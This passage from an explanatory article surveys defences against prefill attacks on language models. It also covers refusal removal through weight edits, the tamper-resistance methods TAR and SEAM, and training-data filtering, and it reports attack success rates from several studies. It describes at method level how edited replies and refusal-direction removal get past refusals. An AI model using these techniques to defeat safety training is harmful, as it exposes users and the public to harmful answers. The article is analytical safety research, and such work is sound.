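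Huawei Cloud offers the same feature for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its documentation, *Prefix Completion* (updated on 6 August 2026), suggests using the feature to complete code, write dialogue for a character and produce texts longer than the model's output limit. For long texts, the user's program collects each piece and sends everything written so far back to the model to continue. The user could edit the partial response before the program sends it back. Both hosts could still screen the request and the finished text.

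By contrast, Anthropic, whose Claude models are not open-weight, has stopped accepting prefills in its newer models. Its older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended them for fixing the format of a reply or keeping a character consistent. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, a changelog dated 2 April 2026 from Agno, which makes software for AI agents, describes a fix for Claude 4.6 and later models, which reject prefills on Amazon's and Google's cloud services too.

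Whether a request can end with a partial assistant reply, or prefill, depends on the model. Anthropic's API reference says such a request returns an error on models without prefill support. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn in an entry for 7 October 2026 that prefills in code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can cause an error on the new Claude Haiku 5.5. The notes present this as a compatibility problem, so it isn't clear whether safety was a reason for the change. Because support varies by model, lists of providers can mislead. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide to software that passes requests to many providers, lists Anthropic alongside DeepSeek and Mistral as supporting the feature.

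The same release notes describe a related check. Programs that hold long conversations with Claude send its earlier reasoning back with each new request, and Haiku 5.5 can reject the request if the user has changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools or an earlier turn. So a host can detect some changes to a conversation, although the generation loop on its own can't. A host could use a similar check to continue its own unfinished replies while rejecting edited ones. Users could still have long texts continued, but they could no longer set the format by typing the opening themselves.

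A rule like this can cover everyone who uses Claude, because outsiders don't have the weights, but for an open-weight model it covers only people who use the host that adopts it. If DeepSeek stopped accepting partial responses through its own interface, Huawei Cloud's customers could still send them to DeepSeek-V3.2, and so could people running local copies.

### When the attacker can remove refusals altogether

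A local user who wants harmful answers can change the weights so that the model rarely refuses, or download a copy that someone else has changed, instead of editing refusals one at a time. Struppek and colleagues used a public copy of this kind, based on Google's Gemma 3 27B, to write most of their prefills.

They also compared prefills with refusal removal. They sent the ClearHarm requests without prefills to three models whose refusal behaviour had been removed, then had GPT-5.2 compare the harmful answers from the two methods.

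| Model | Attack success rate after refusal removal | Answers GPT-5.2 preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | Refusal removal, in 92.2% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | Refusal removal, in 85.8% of cases |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.3% | Prefill, in 86.9% of cases |

Struppek and colleagues describe these success rates as roughly matching what an attacker achieves using all their prefills. But that attacker makes 115 attempts per request, compared with five for the altered models. A fairer comparison is with the best single prefill strategy, which also allows five attempts. By that measure, refusal removal was much more effective on Qwen3-Next Thinking (78.2% against about 32%), while the two methods performed similarly on the other two models. A tailored prefill closed the gap on Qwen3-Next Thinking, but only when the researchers also cut the model's reasoning short.

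The comparison of answer quality is less reliable, and Struppek and colleagues call it preliminary. For each request, they took the most helpful answer from each method, preferring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 compare the pair in both orders for clarity, completeness and depth, but not accuracy. The prefill answer could come from many more attempts, which should have favoured prefills. Refusal removal still won on the Qwen models, so that result is fairly convincing. The advantage for prefills on GPT-OSS may partly reflect the extra attempts. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailored prefills raised the share of wins for prefills from about 8% to 28.5%. Removing refusals may also have damaged some of the altered models' general abilities.

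These results support the objection that making a model resist edits achieves little while people can remove its refusals entirely. The objection seems right for a determined attacker with a local copy. Even if recovery training defeated every edit they tried, they could still switch to a copy with its refusals removed and get answers of similar or better quality.

The objection doesn't apply to hosts that accept partial responses, because their users can edit a reply but can't change the weights. A model that returns to refusing therefore protects the service even if its other checks fail. The same is true when one person chooses a local model for others to use. If the library installs its assistant, with an "edit reply" button, on a shared computer, readers can change a refusal but may not have permission to install a different model.

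Defences can also make misuse harder, but this is a weaker argument for them. Although removing refusals takes more effort than editing a sentence, someone has to do it only once for each model, and everyone else can then download the altered copy. Defences therefore add the most effort just after a release, before altered copies are available.

Casual misuse is harder to assess because the comparison by Struppek and colleagues measures what attacks can achieve, not how many people would try them. Someone who gets a refusal in a chat program with an edit button might edit the refusal on impulse. Probably fewer people would go looking for an altered model, so resistance to edits is worth having.

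### Safeguards against changes to the weights

Some developers try to make the weights themselves hard to alter for harmful purposes, a property called tamper resistance. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two such methods, TAR and SEAM, which aim to stop people from retraining a model on harmful examples.

During safety training, TAR repeatedly simulates a harmful retraining attack on the model. It then adjusts the original parameters so that the model would still tend to refuse after the attack.

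SEAM instead tries to make harmful retraining damage the model. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers (the direction that raises it fastest) and b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM's training lowers their cosine similarity,

g·b / (‖g‖ ‖b‖),

which is −1 when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who trains the model on harmful answers moves the parameters by a small step −ηg. The loss on ordinary answers then changes by approximately

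−η g·b,

which is positive when g·b is negative. The model gets better at harmful answers, but worse at everything else.

This protects against an attacker who follows the harmful gradient. A prefill doesn't change the parameters. The common way of removing refusals does change them, but without training. It finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and alters the weights to suppress it. Kuo and colleagues tried both attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the table gives their success rates.

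| Requests and safeguard | No attack | Fixed prefill | Refusal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ordinary model | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench, ordinary model | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

The prefill column is weak evidence of whether these safeguards protect against edited replies. Kuo and colleagues used one stock opening, which had little effect even on the unprotected model, and Struppek and colleagues also found that stock phrases of agreement make weak prefills. A fair test would need prefills that reliably work on the unprotected model.

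The refusal-removal column has the opposite problem, because it counts a request as a success if any of 96 altered versions of the model answered it. With a single version chosen at random, SEAM's rate was only 4% on both sets of requests. But when Kuo and colleagues first tried the versions on separate requests and kept the best one, it reached 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench. An attacker has to choose only once, so SEAM offers little protection against refusal removal.

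TAR looks stronger, but its results are hard to interpret. On HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues report success rates of 33% in one table and 77% in another for what they describe as the same full search. Some of TAR's apparent safety may also come from being less capable, since it scored 47.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

Kuo and colleagues then trained models to remain safe after a simulated removal of their refusals. On Gemma 3 1B, this lowered the success rate of refusal removal from 93% to 49%, and that of the fixed prefill from 20% to 5%. The drop for the prefill is encouraging because the training didn't target prefills. However, the model also refused 11% of ordinary instructions, up from none. On Llama-3.1-8B, even when this training was combined with TAR, the success rates were still 43% for harmful retraining and 67%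 for refusal removal.

None of these experiments used an edited refusal. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that studies of tamper resistance are hard to compare because each uses its own attacks and measures. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards will remain vulnerable as long as they suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

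### Leaving the knowledge out

Suppose the library's model had never seen any text that revealed the ending of a particular novel. A reader could still edit its refusal to "The murderer is the", and the model would probably go on to name a suspect. But if the book has twelve equally plausible suspects, the answer would be right about one time in twelve, however she worded the edit. Editing can make a model answer, but it can't retrieve a fact the model never learned, so this protection remains even if the refusal doesn't survive.

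O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a small classifier checked some of these documents and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

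The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of the targeted topics with proxy questions that are not very dangerous themselves. A model can beat chance on such questions without knowing the subject (always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test), so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format that never showed the model the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

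The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with existing safeguards added after the main training. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the filtered-out knowledge either, although it quickly undid a competing safeguard.

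Ten thousand steps is still not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who could do this could easily continue for longer. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Getting such data is much harder than changing a few words in a refusal.

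The main experiments included neither prefills nor edited refusals. The models were base models, so they had no trained refusals to edit. The closest tests added text before the question, either 16 example questions with answers or text optimised to draw out the knowledge. The filtered models held up well against both in the harder format. This suggests that an edit would also fail to recover the missing knowledge, but that needs testing on a filtered chat model, and on larger models, which may be able to work out missing facts from related science.

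Filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models could answer them well when given the relevant summary. Also training the models to scramble their internal processing of harmful text prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

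An edit can supply information in the same way. The library reader could paste the novel's last chapter into the reply and ask for the murderer's name, but she would then have little need for the assistant because she could read the chapter herself. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use without the model. The argument is weaker for technical material that a person can find but not understand, because the model could explain it.

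Filtering also works against only some kinds of harm. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse. A model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening letter, so it could still write one after an attacker edits its refusal. Filtering also has to happen before the main training, so it can't protect models that have already been released.

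A test of edited refusals on a filtered model should report how often the model answers and, separately, how often the answer is correct. The model might continue from the edit with confident instructions that are wrong, and a judge that doesn't check facts could count them as harmful. Filtering could still work even if the model answered just as often, as long as its answers were rarely correct.
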